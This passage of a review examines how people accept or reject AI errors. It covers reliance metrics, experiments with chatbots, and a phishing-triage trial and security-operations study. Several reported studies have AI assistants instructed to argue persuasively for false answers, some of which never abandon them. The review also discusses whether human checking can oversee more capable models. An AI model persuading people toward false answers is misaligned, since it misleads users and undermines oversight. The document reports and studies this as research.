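The ranking can also reverse depending on whether the ratio describes acceptances or rejections. Across all 100 verdicts, X accepts correct ones 1.5 times as readily as wrong ones (0.90/0.60), and Y twice as readily (0.60/0.30), so Y ranks higher. But X rejects wrong verdicts 4 times as readily as correct ones (0.40/0.10), and Y only 1.75 times as readily (0.70/0.40), so X ranks higher on rejections. Both comparisons are sound, because Y's acceptances are better evidence that a verdict is correct and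 X's rejections are better evidence that it is wrong.

### When a higher RSR is bad news

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows that RSR can be misleading when read alone. In the study, 46 lay people in the United Kingdom decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, answering before and after seeing an AI tool's prediction. Half of the trials used a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other half used a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate.

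| | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Average RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Average RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

By the RSR measure, the skewed model made people better at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.011). But they had nearly stopped taking its advice, even when it was right and they were wrong. Dividing the averages as Bo and colleagues do gives a ratio of about 1.3 for the balanced model and 0.5 for the skewed one, so people using the skewed model adopted wrong advice about twice as often as correct advice when they had the chance. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the pattern in the model's errors and gave up on using its advice.

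The experiment also showed a weakness in every measure that depends on a first answer. Over the trials with the skewed model, participants' first answers drifted toward its bias, and they increasingly chose dengue before seeing any advice. If a person adopts a model's bias, later cases of its influence look like independent agreement, and RAIR and RSR exclude them. In a long experiment, or with a tool that analysts use every day, the model's measured influence could therefore shrink as its actual influence grows.

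### When the answer is a number

An analyst may have to estimate how many files left the network. Between accepting the model's figure and ignoring it, there are many intermediate positions, and weight of advice measures how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst first estimates 2,000 files, the model's estimate is 8,000, and the analyst settles on 5,000. The weight of advice is 3,000/6,000, or 0.5, where 0 means the analyst ignored the advice and 1 means the analyst fully adopted it. If the true number is 4,800, the model's estimate was further off than the analyst's first one, but moving halfway toward it brought the analyst within 200 files of the truth. The weight of advice would still be 0.5 if the true number were 2,000 and the advice had pulled the analyst away from a perfect estimate.

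The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One of Bo and colleagues' participants, judging how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, first guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then guessed 4,480. The formula gives 3,880/(−56), or −69.3. The researchers dropped values above 5 or below −5. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may come from everyone moving halfway to the advice, or from half the people adopting it fully and half ignoring it.

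To calculate RSR for these estimates, the researchers had to decide how large a move counted as reliance. Among participants who saw ordinary advice, RSR was 0.15 if any real movement counted, 0.39 if people had to move more than halfway to the advised figure, and 0.68 if they had to adopt it almost completely. The same people therefore look over four times as resistant to bad advice under the last threshold as under the first.

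Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice is the only common measure that extends beyond discrete answers, and it still requires numerical answers. For text, they suggest comparing a person's draft with the final version, or scoring how closely each sentence and paragraph matches the model's. These comparisons measure how much of the model's text the person kept, but not whether that text was wrong.

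### Confidence and accuracy

Acceptance is a yes or a no, but an analyst may accept one verdict with certainty and another with a shrug. If researchers ask people how likely each output is to be correct, they can calculate

confidence gap = average confidence that the outputs are correct − share of outputs that are correct

If an analyst is on average 85% confident in a model's verdicts and 70% of them are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A positive gap indicates that the analyst overrates the model. But an analyst who rated every verdict 70% likely to be correct would have a gap of zero and still be unable to tell which verdicts were wrong. Researchers therefore also need to compare confidence in correct verdicts with confidence in wrong ones.

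Bo and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own answers, which is different from confidence in the model. People rated it on a five-point scale before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly (p = 0.02). An organisation that sent only its analysts' low-confidence decisions for review would miss many of these mistakes.

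In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately than before.

### Too little suspicion or too little information?

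An analyst may accept an error because nothing available would have revealed it, because the analyst trusts the model too much in general, or because the analyst doubted correct verdicts instead of incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues try to separate these causes with a decision-theoretic framework that compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task with the same evidence and payoffs.

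The framework divides the gap between people and this ideal into two losses. Bo and colleagues call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "misreliance", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination errors".

For X and Y, suppose each right judgment earns one point, and an ideal analyst could use the logs and the backup schedule to identify 24 of the 30 wrong verdicts, while the other six look exactly like correct ones. The ideal analyst rejects the 24 and scores 94, losing six points that no amount of care could recover because the necessary information is missing. Now suppose the ideal analyst must reject exactly as many verdicts as X (19) or Y (49) did, but may choose which.

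| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal analyst | 94 | 94 |
| Ideal analyst with this person's number of rejections | 89 | about 73 |
| Actual score | 75 | 63 |
| Points lost by rejecting too few or too many | 5 | about 21 |
| Points lost by rejecting the wrong ones | 14 | about 10 |

Y's figure is 73 because the ideal analyst, after rejecting the 24 detectable errors, must reject another 25 of the remaining 76 verdicts. These 76 all look alike, and only about two of the 25 rejected will be wrong.

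Y loses the most points by rejecting too often, and X by choosing the wrong verdicts to reject. X can still be better at spotting errors, as measured by d', because the last row counts the points each person lost at their own rejection rate. Someone who rejects 49 verdicts when only 30 are wrong has already lost so many points that they can lose fewer through poor choices.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If missing a theft costs five times as much as a needless investigation, X loses more than Y on both counts. An advantage of the framework is that researchers must state which mistakes matter, which d' does not show. But the framework is also hard to apply. The figure of 24 detectable errors is invented here, and a real company would have to establish what its evidence can reveal for each alert. That would be very difficult for a ten-page generated assessment.

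### Grading the outcome or the judgement

Whether the six undetectable errors count is a separate question from whether X deserves blame for them. The definition that He and colleagues use contains both standards. They write that people should rely on an AI when it is accurate, or "perhaps more precisely, when it is more accurate than humans". The first grades the outcome, and the second is close to Fok and Weld's strategy-graded view.

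The skewed disease model shows how sensible doubt can lower a participant's score. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, but the cases drawn from that model over-represented dengue. It was reasonable to doubt a dengue verdict given what they had been told, but doing so lowered their RAIR if the verdict was correct. Some of the "under-reliance" in that experiment may have been good judgement in a misleading sample.

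Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance even more by its outcome, at least for open-ended uses where no answer key exists. They propose calling reliance on the model appropriate if the person achieves the desired result and excessive if not. This suits someone asking for help with a plan, but in analytic work it makes the score depend too much on luck. If an analyst relies on the model and closes the alert as a backup, but the thief never opens the stolen archive, no harm follows and the analyst's reliance would count as appropriate.

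They also recommend tracking whether people check the model's answers, for example by recording clicks on sources. People who rely heavily on a model and seldom check its answers may be over-relying on it, even when the usual measures show no problem. Clicks would distinguish an analyst who rejected the backup verdict after opening the schedule from one who rejects every answer. They would also distinguish an analyst who accepted the verdict because the schedule was out of date from one who never opened it.

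The company can keep both grades by counting every accepted error as a missed theft but scoring the analyst only on errors the analyst could have detected from the available evidence. If all 12 errors X rejected were among the 24 detectable ones, X's rejection rate would be 50% instead of 40%.

### Experts who noticed errors and kept their scores

A recent experiment with teachers restricted its errors in this way. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built a language-model judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by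 at least two points. They told participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

The researchers analyzed 26 of the 34 altered scores and discarded the rest, including any that an expert could not have checked from the video alone. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the altered score at 1 or 2. By that rule, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. Those rates give a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so as a group the experts resembled X. They could tell wrong scores from right ones fairly well but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

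The 44% depends on the cut-off, since an expert who rated their agreement with a planted error as 3, which expresses doubt, did not count as catching it. Dong and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve, which uses the whole agreement scale. It was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error has a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

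The experts rarely revised their own scores, whether the AI was wrong (21% of ratings) or right (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their ratings. But keeping one's own score is usually the right response to a planted error. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved toward the false score, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. More than half of the errors escaped notice as measured by stated agreement, but hardly any led experts to move their own scores toward the false one.

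The answer key is open to question because one researcher finalized it after reading the AI's commentary. However, the area under the curve barely changed when the researchers used the experts' unaided scores as the key. The experts disagreed considerably before seeing the AI's output, so some of their objections to planted scores may have been ordinary differences of opinion.

Scoring the videos first probably also protected the experts, since one who felt vaguely uneasy about the AI's number could keep their own earlier score. The night-shift analyst has no earlier answer to keep, so the wrong verdict stands unless they act on their doubt.

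## How often do people accept a wrong answer, and does a better model make it worse?

Lay people usually accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether a chatbot's advice was right. In one of their experiments, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They therefore rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 1.14. Analyst X in the earlier example, with a d' of 1.03 and a c of 0.77, was better at spotting errors and more willing to reject answers.

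Some people would have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot, but it did cause some of the mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that Shaw and Nave found people became less accurate and more confident when they consulted a chatbot that gave wrong answers, and that neither bonuses nor time pressure removed the effect. The paper adds that Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer.

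### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can reject an answer by saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, to see how often people do this. Everyone answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

The researchers asked about details that online text seldom mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time without being told to. The results therefore show what happens when the advice is nearly always wrong. They cannot show how often people accept errors from a model that is usually right.

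In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could choose whether to ask the model about each question. In the last one, its advice appeared automatically. "Paid" in the table means that participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
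|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid half of the fourth study, 38% of answers were wrong without AI and 92% were wrong with it. Of that 54-point rise, 34 points correspond to answers that would otherwise have been "I don't know", and 20 to answers that would otherwise have been correct.

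In the second study, the only one of the five to measure confidence, unpaid participants were also more confident with AI, rating their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without it.

Payment helped somewhat. Participants asked the model less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the third study) and got more answers right when they had access to it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they did not find this in any of the three paid experiments. In the third and fourth studies, payment raised the rate of these answers by about six points among people with AI, but the rate was still far lower than in the groups without AI.

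The paid participants should have abstained more often. Under the payment rule, answering paid off only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth study, people with AI were right 14% of the time and wrong 79% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about four cents for people without AI.

Accepting these wrong answers could still be sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be, because the advice was wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked the questions to defeat the model. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all of them failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has a reason to defer to it, and that could count as appropriate reliance under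 Fok and Weld's strategy-graded definition.

The effect of payment is better evidence that people deferred too much. Paid and unpaid participants received the same advice, but a few cents led some people to ignore it and answer correctly, which they could have done without the money.

### An assistant that is wrong every time

People might reject more errors once they have seen a tool fail. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending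 on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's first answer.

Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how many people ended the fifth conversation with the assistant's answer.

| | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
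| Confident participants, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident participants, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 undergraduates. In both, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the assistant gave about half of them a false answer. The last two rows come from a third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, where the fifth question was the one each person had been most confidently right about (95% confident on average). Each acceptance in those rows therefore means the assistant persuaded a student to abandon a correct answer. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351).

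Without feedback, participants followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, they did so even though they rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors. Even with feedback, unsure participants sided with the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

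These figures probably overstate how often people accept ordinary errors, because the assistant had instructions to persuade and always took the opposite side in the last conversation, and participants earned nothing for accuracy. Persuasion had a large effect in the third experiment, where 42% of people accepted the false answer after a conversation, compared with 17% when the assistant only asserted which answer was correct.

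Knowledge gave people some protection, but only when they were already sure of their answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not affect the comparison. They estimate that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Analysts who ask a model about things they don't know are in the same position as the 50% group.

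Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start but no better at resisting the assistant. Those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it somewhat better. Only 3% of the ratings claimed advanced expertise, so the experiments provide little evidence about professionals.

The third row of the table is the most direct evidence that a better model can make people worse at rejecting its errors. 67% of people accepted a false claim from an assistant that had been right so far, compared with 21% from one that had been wrong. This difference appeared only when people learned whether the assistant's earlier answers were correct. Many analysts never find out whether a verdict they accepted was correct, so their reliance may depend more on their initial expectations of the tool than on its accuracy.

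Those expectations seem to be high. A fourth experiment tested American adults recruited online, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the assistant. People who disagreed with the assistant in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, but chance could explain the increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems, and that errors lower that trust more than successes raise it.

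### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Nearly all the advice in the film experiments was wrong, as was at least half the advice in many of the conversations. Models in use are mostly right, so a sensible person should treat their advice differently. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who talked to a model about difficult questions scored higher than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

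*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and proposes a simpler explanation for the factual questions, which is that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This would explain why conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 human turns on average against 5.6), and why people did best when they did not talk to the model at all.

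The pattern does not prove that participants already knew the answers, because people also talk longer about harder questions. It did not appear for questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full and whose answers participants could not have known in advance.

The rule works well while people know things the model doesn't. Suppose someone recognises every answer they know and accepts the model's on everything else. Then

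gain over the model alone = share of answers the model gets wrong × share of those that the person knows

If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and the person using it knows enough to correct 40% of those errors, together they are right 82% of the time, 12 points more than the model alone. If a newer model is wrong on only 10% of questions, and these are mostly hard ones, the person might be able to correct only 10% of the errors. Together they would then be right 91% of the time, but that is only 1 point more than the newer model alone.

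The person in this example is as careful and knowledgeable as before and follows the same rule, but the model no longer makes most of the errors the person used to correct. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that this kind of strategy cannot provide meaningful oversight of more capable models. It catches an error only when the person happens to know the right answer, and it involves no skill at judging the model's reasoning.

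In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions about factual knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, which is under a third of the model's errors.

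Even that third was hard to use. Xu and colleagues tried to assign each question to either the model or the people, whichever was more likely to get it right, based on their stated confidence. The best version scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

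### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, so that they would have to judge the model's answers instead of relying on what they knew. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answers were right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

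In the smaller task, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. The model had originally got exactly one of each participant's four questions wrong. Details in *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, show that 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to that question.

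That figure overstates how many errors people detected. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and gave arguments for it. A few other participants misclicked, already knew the answer, asked an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways. Those 40 cases make up only 21% of the original errors.

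Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave each person 48 questions over several weeks. Participants estimated how likely each possible answer was, read an answer from GPT-4, updated their estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

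Neither group beat the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people who did the research without AI averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 participants with AI, and two scored lower than nearly all of them.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants grew more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants became surer of wrong answers even in the second wave of recruitment, when they earned an additional $15 for most of the questions they got right.

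Some of that growing confidence was reasonable. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 150 right and 50 wrong, and a careful person who researches them finds half of the errors without doubting any of the right answers. Of the remaining 175 answers, 150 are right, or 86%. The person's confidence in each remaining answer should therefore rise from 75% to 86%, including the 25 wrong answers they missed.

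The bias is to treat a weak search for contrary evidence as a strong one. Participants who did not understand a legal rule could not have recognised evidence that the model had misread it, so finding none should hardly have increased their confidence in the model's answer. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 suggested for its own wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer, so following those suggestions made the search look more thorough than it was.

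Showing people two possible answers instead of one did not solve the problem either. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 on questions it had answered incorrectly, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.213).

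The researchers take this as evidence of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude it, since people did no worse with the wrong suggestions than without help. But people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even though the second was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

### Are rare errors missed more often?

Even an analyst with perfect attention would miss a larger share of errors as they became rarer, so the misses that people often blame on complacency can have another cause.

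Signal detection theory shows why. The threshold for rejection that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

c = (1 / d') × ln[(correct verdicts / wrong verdicts) × (cost of rejecting a correct verdict / cost of accepting a wrong one)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. As wrong verdicts become rarer, the first ratio grows and the best threshold rises, because a suspicious-looking verdict is more likely to be a correct one that merely looks odd. The table shows what an ideal analyst would do with 1,000 verdicts if d' stays at 1 and missing a theft costs ten times as much as a needless investigation.

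| Verdicts that are wrong | Share of wrong verdicts rejected | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92% | 16 | 529 |
| 100 | 73% | 27 | 312 |
| 50 | 44% | 28 | 120 |
| 10 | 4% | 10 | 3 |

When the model improves from 200 errors to 50, the ideal analyst lets more thefts through, 28 instead of 16. The company is still better off because it avoids about 400 needless investigations, which together cost more than the 12 additional thefts. When the model makes only ten errors, the analyst accepts almost everything. The share of errors caught falls from 92% with 200 errors to 4% with ten. A manager who looked only at that share might blame the staff for negligence, although they had made the best use of the information they had.

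Lost vigilance, by contrast, lowers d' itself, because an analyst who stops opening the backup schedule gives up information that would have distinguished wrong verdicts from correct ones. If d' fell to 0.5 when 50 verdicts in 1,000 were wrong, even the best threshold would catch only 15% of the wrong ones instead of 44%. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see how people treat both correct and wrong outputs, and whether they still look at the evidence.

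There is fairly good evidence that people defer reasonably. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback followed an assistant more after it had been right, and in the study by Anthis and colleagues, people bid more for a tool after seeing fewer induced errors. The students in the blood-cell experiment knew when cancerous cells were rare, so some of their misses may reflect a higher threshold rather than poorer attention. These results show that people move their threshold in the direction the formula recommends, but not that they set it in the right place.

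There is also evidence that the errors become harder to catch. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study knew the answers to only a minority of the questions the model got wrong, and Jain and colleagues found that raters working alone did worse on sentences that the study's fact-checker had misjudged. More capable models may also argue better for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues (2024) had models of different strengths argue for assigned answers, whether or not they were true. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models, and so made more mistakes.

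Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern. In 4.6% of conversations, OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 gave up a false position it had been told to defend, while GPT-5 never did so on comparable questions. These results apply more directly to a model set up to mislead than to one that errs by accident, which has no such instructions.

There is much less evidence for lost vigilance. The film experiments show that people can try harder when money is at stake, but the advice was almost always wrong, so they don't test what happens when errors become rare. Recchia and colleagues didn't test this either, since they kept the model's accuracy at 75% throughout. Without feedback, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues mostly did not come to rely more on the assistant from one conversation to the next, which is evidence against people quickly becoming complacent. But they had only five short conversations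 in one sitting, while an analyst may read thousands of correct verdicts before the next wrong one.

A better test would run for several weeks and give two groups of analysts the same few wrong verdicts, mixed with many correct verdicts for the first group and with other wrong ones for the second. The researchers would record which logs the analysts opened. If the first group opened as many logs as the second but rejected fewer verdicts, both correct and wrong, its analysts would be deferring to a model whose record justified it. If they had stopped opening the logs, they would miss errors they could have found there, even if they had good reasons to trust the model.

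## Do security and intelligence analysts reject wrong outputs?

Working security analysts rejected about half of an AI agent's wrong verdicts in Microsoft's trial of its own product, which sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 analysts from outside the company each marked 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. There is no comparable figure for intelligence analysts.

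### Planted errors in a phishing queue

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent got all 93 right, so Bono had to create errors to study. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and replaced its reasons with those it had given for a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the reasons written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also made false "malicious" verdicts for some harmless emails, and checked that the false reasons didn't obviously contradict the email.

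Each queue contained one false positive and one false negative, so the agent was right in four of its five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" ones.

Each analyst was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group, of 56 analysts, saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the five emails it called malicious listed first. They also read that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which exactly matched its accuracy on the emails in their queue. The second group, of 59 analysts, saw the emails in the same order but with no mention of AI. The control group, of 52 analysts, had no AI and saw the emails in random order. All three groups could open screenshots, the raw text of each email and a list of its links.

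Participants earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless one. Those who completed the task in good faith received $35 to $85, depending on how their speed and accuracy ranked against everyone else's.

| | Analysts who saw the verdict | Controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a false "not malicious" verdict | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
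| Accepted a correct "not malicious" verdict | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Accepted a false "malicious" verdict | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Accepted a correct "malicious" verdict | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |

Controls saw no verdicts, so "accepted" in their column means that they gave the same answer as the agent on their own.

The top row matters most to a company, because each time an analyst accepts that false verdict, a phishing email gets through. Roughly 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack, compared with about nine of the 52 controls. Under Jain and colleagues' narrower definition, which counts only the harm the AI adds, over-reliance was 29 percentage points.

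False "malicious" verdicts seem to have misled analysts less. The control group also judged 48% of those harmless emails to be malicious, so the emails must have looked suspicious. But each analyst saw only one such verdict, and with groups this small the true effect could be anything from a 13-point fall in acceptance to a 25-point rise.

### Less able to tell, or less ready to object?

Signal detection helps explain the 29 points. Bono does not calculate these scores, but they follow from his published percentages if "malicious" counts as rejecting a "not malicious" verdict, and "not malicious" as rejecting a "malicious" one.

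| | d', saw the verdict | d', controls | c, saw the verdict | c, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious" verdicts | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.49 | −0.28 |
| "Malicious" verdicts | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

For "not malicious" verdicts, the groups hardly differ in sensitivity (d'), and chance could easily account for the gap, but they differ a great deal in criterion (c). Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts could tell phishing from harmless email about as well as the controls, but they needed much stronger suspicion before contradicting a "not malicious" verdict. They caught fewer attacks and also raised fewer false alarms (14%, against 35% for the controls).

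These rates are pooled across analysts, and one false "not malicious" verdict per person is too few to calculate individual scores. Pooling people who have different thresholds usually underestimates the typical person's d'.

With their higher threshold, analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 18.5 points on the 20 emails judged "not malicious" (19 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.54), and controls averaged about 15.7. Accepting all 20 verdicts would have earned 19. With 19 correct verdicts for every wrong one, and a missed attack forfeiting four times as many points as a false alarm, the best threshold is a c of about 1.32. At 0.49, the analysts objected more often than the points justified.

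A missed attack may do far more harm than four false alarms, though. Controls raised about four more false alarms per queue than the analysts who saw the verdicts, and caught 0.29 more attacks. Working without the verdicts is therefore better for any company that would accept 14 extra false alarms to stop one more phishing email, as a company whose last breach began with a stolen password probably would.

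The false "not malicious" verdict may not fully explain the analysts' errors. Analysts who saw it met the email among the last 20 in their queue, 19 of which were harmless, while controls could meet the same email at any point in a mixed queue. A long run of harmless emails may itself make analysts less suspicious, as the blood-cell experiment suggests. The 59 analysts who had the sorted queue without the verdicts could settle this, but Bono leaves them out of the comparison of responses to right and wrong verdicts.

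The planted errors were probably also easier to catch than real ones, because an email that the agent actually misclassifies is likely to fool more people. The planted errors used phishing emails that the agent had correctly identified, and the control group caught these about as often as the other phishing emails (83% and 82%).

### Should people check what the agent clears?

Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this practice, arguing that reviewing those emails takes time and adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent's classifications.

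His own figures make the second half of that argument look weak. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict rejected it 54% of the time. They catch about 81% of the malicious emails if they review the whole queue, but about 70% if they see only what the agent flags, because the agent fails to flag one of the five malicious emails in each queue.

The argument about time is stronger. Analysts spent an average of 1.8 minutes on each harmless email and 2.8 minutes on each malicious one, assuming the paper is mistaken in giving the unit as seconds, which would mean they sorted 25 emails in under a minute. Reviewing the 20 cleared emails would then take 36 minutes and catch 0.54 attacks. That is about 67 minutes of work and five false alarms for each additional attack caught. Both figures would probably be higher in live operation, because only about 12% of reported emails were malicious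 in Microsoft's random sample, compared with 20% in the experiment.

Each company can decide whether intercepting one more phishing email is worth an hour of an analyst's time, and many would say it is. The calculation also omits that if nobody looks at cleared emails, nobody finds out when the agent starts to miss more attacks. A company could avoid this by having analysts check a random sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden.

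The trial's headline results depend on the same practice. Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and improved by 77% on F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real. Both figures combine the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest, and come from a set of emails where the agent made no natural mistakes. Counting the planted errors reduces the speed advantage to about 3 times at the experiment's 20% rate of malicious emails. The share of attacks caught is then 70% with the agent and 79% without it. That difference falls to four points after adjustment for experience and could be due to chance (p = 0.497).

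He also concludes, with better evidence, that analysts do not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than controls did. The analysts had shifted their attention to the emails the agent flagged, which is sensible if it flags the right ones.

### Overruling alarms but not all-clears

In live work, too, analysts seem much more willing to overrule a model's alarm than its all-clear. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the security operations center of a large university, where student analysts sort alerts. Two of the researchers worked shifts there and built an assistant that uses a language model to look up evidence and draft a report. In the last months of the study, six other analysts used it on 108 tickets, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

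Analysts used text from the draft in the final report on 91% of tickets but kept the assistant's verdict on only 67%, so they were clearly reading the drafts and not just forwarding them.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

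Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less alarming. No analyst overturned a "benign" verdict. These counts are derived from the totals that Banstola and colleagues report.

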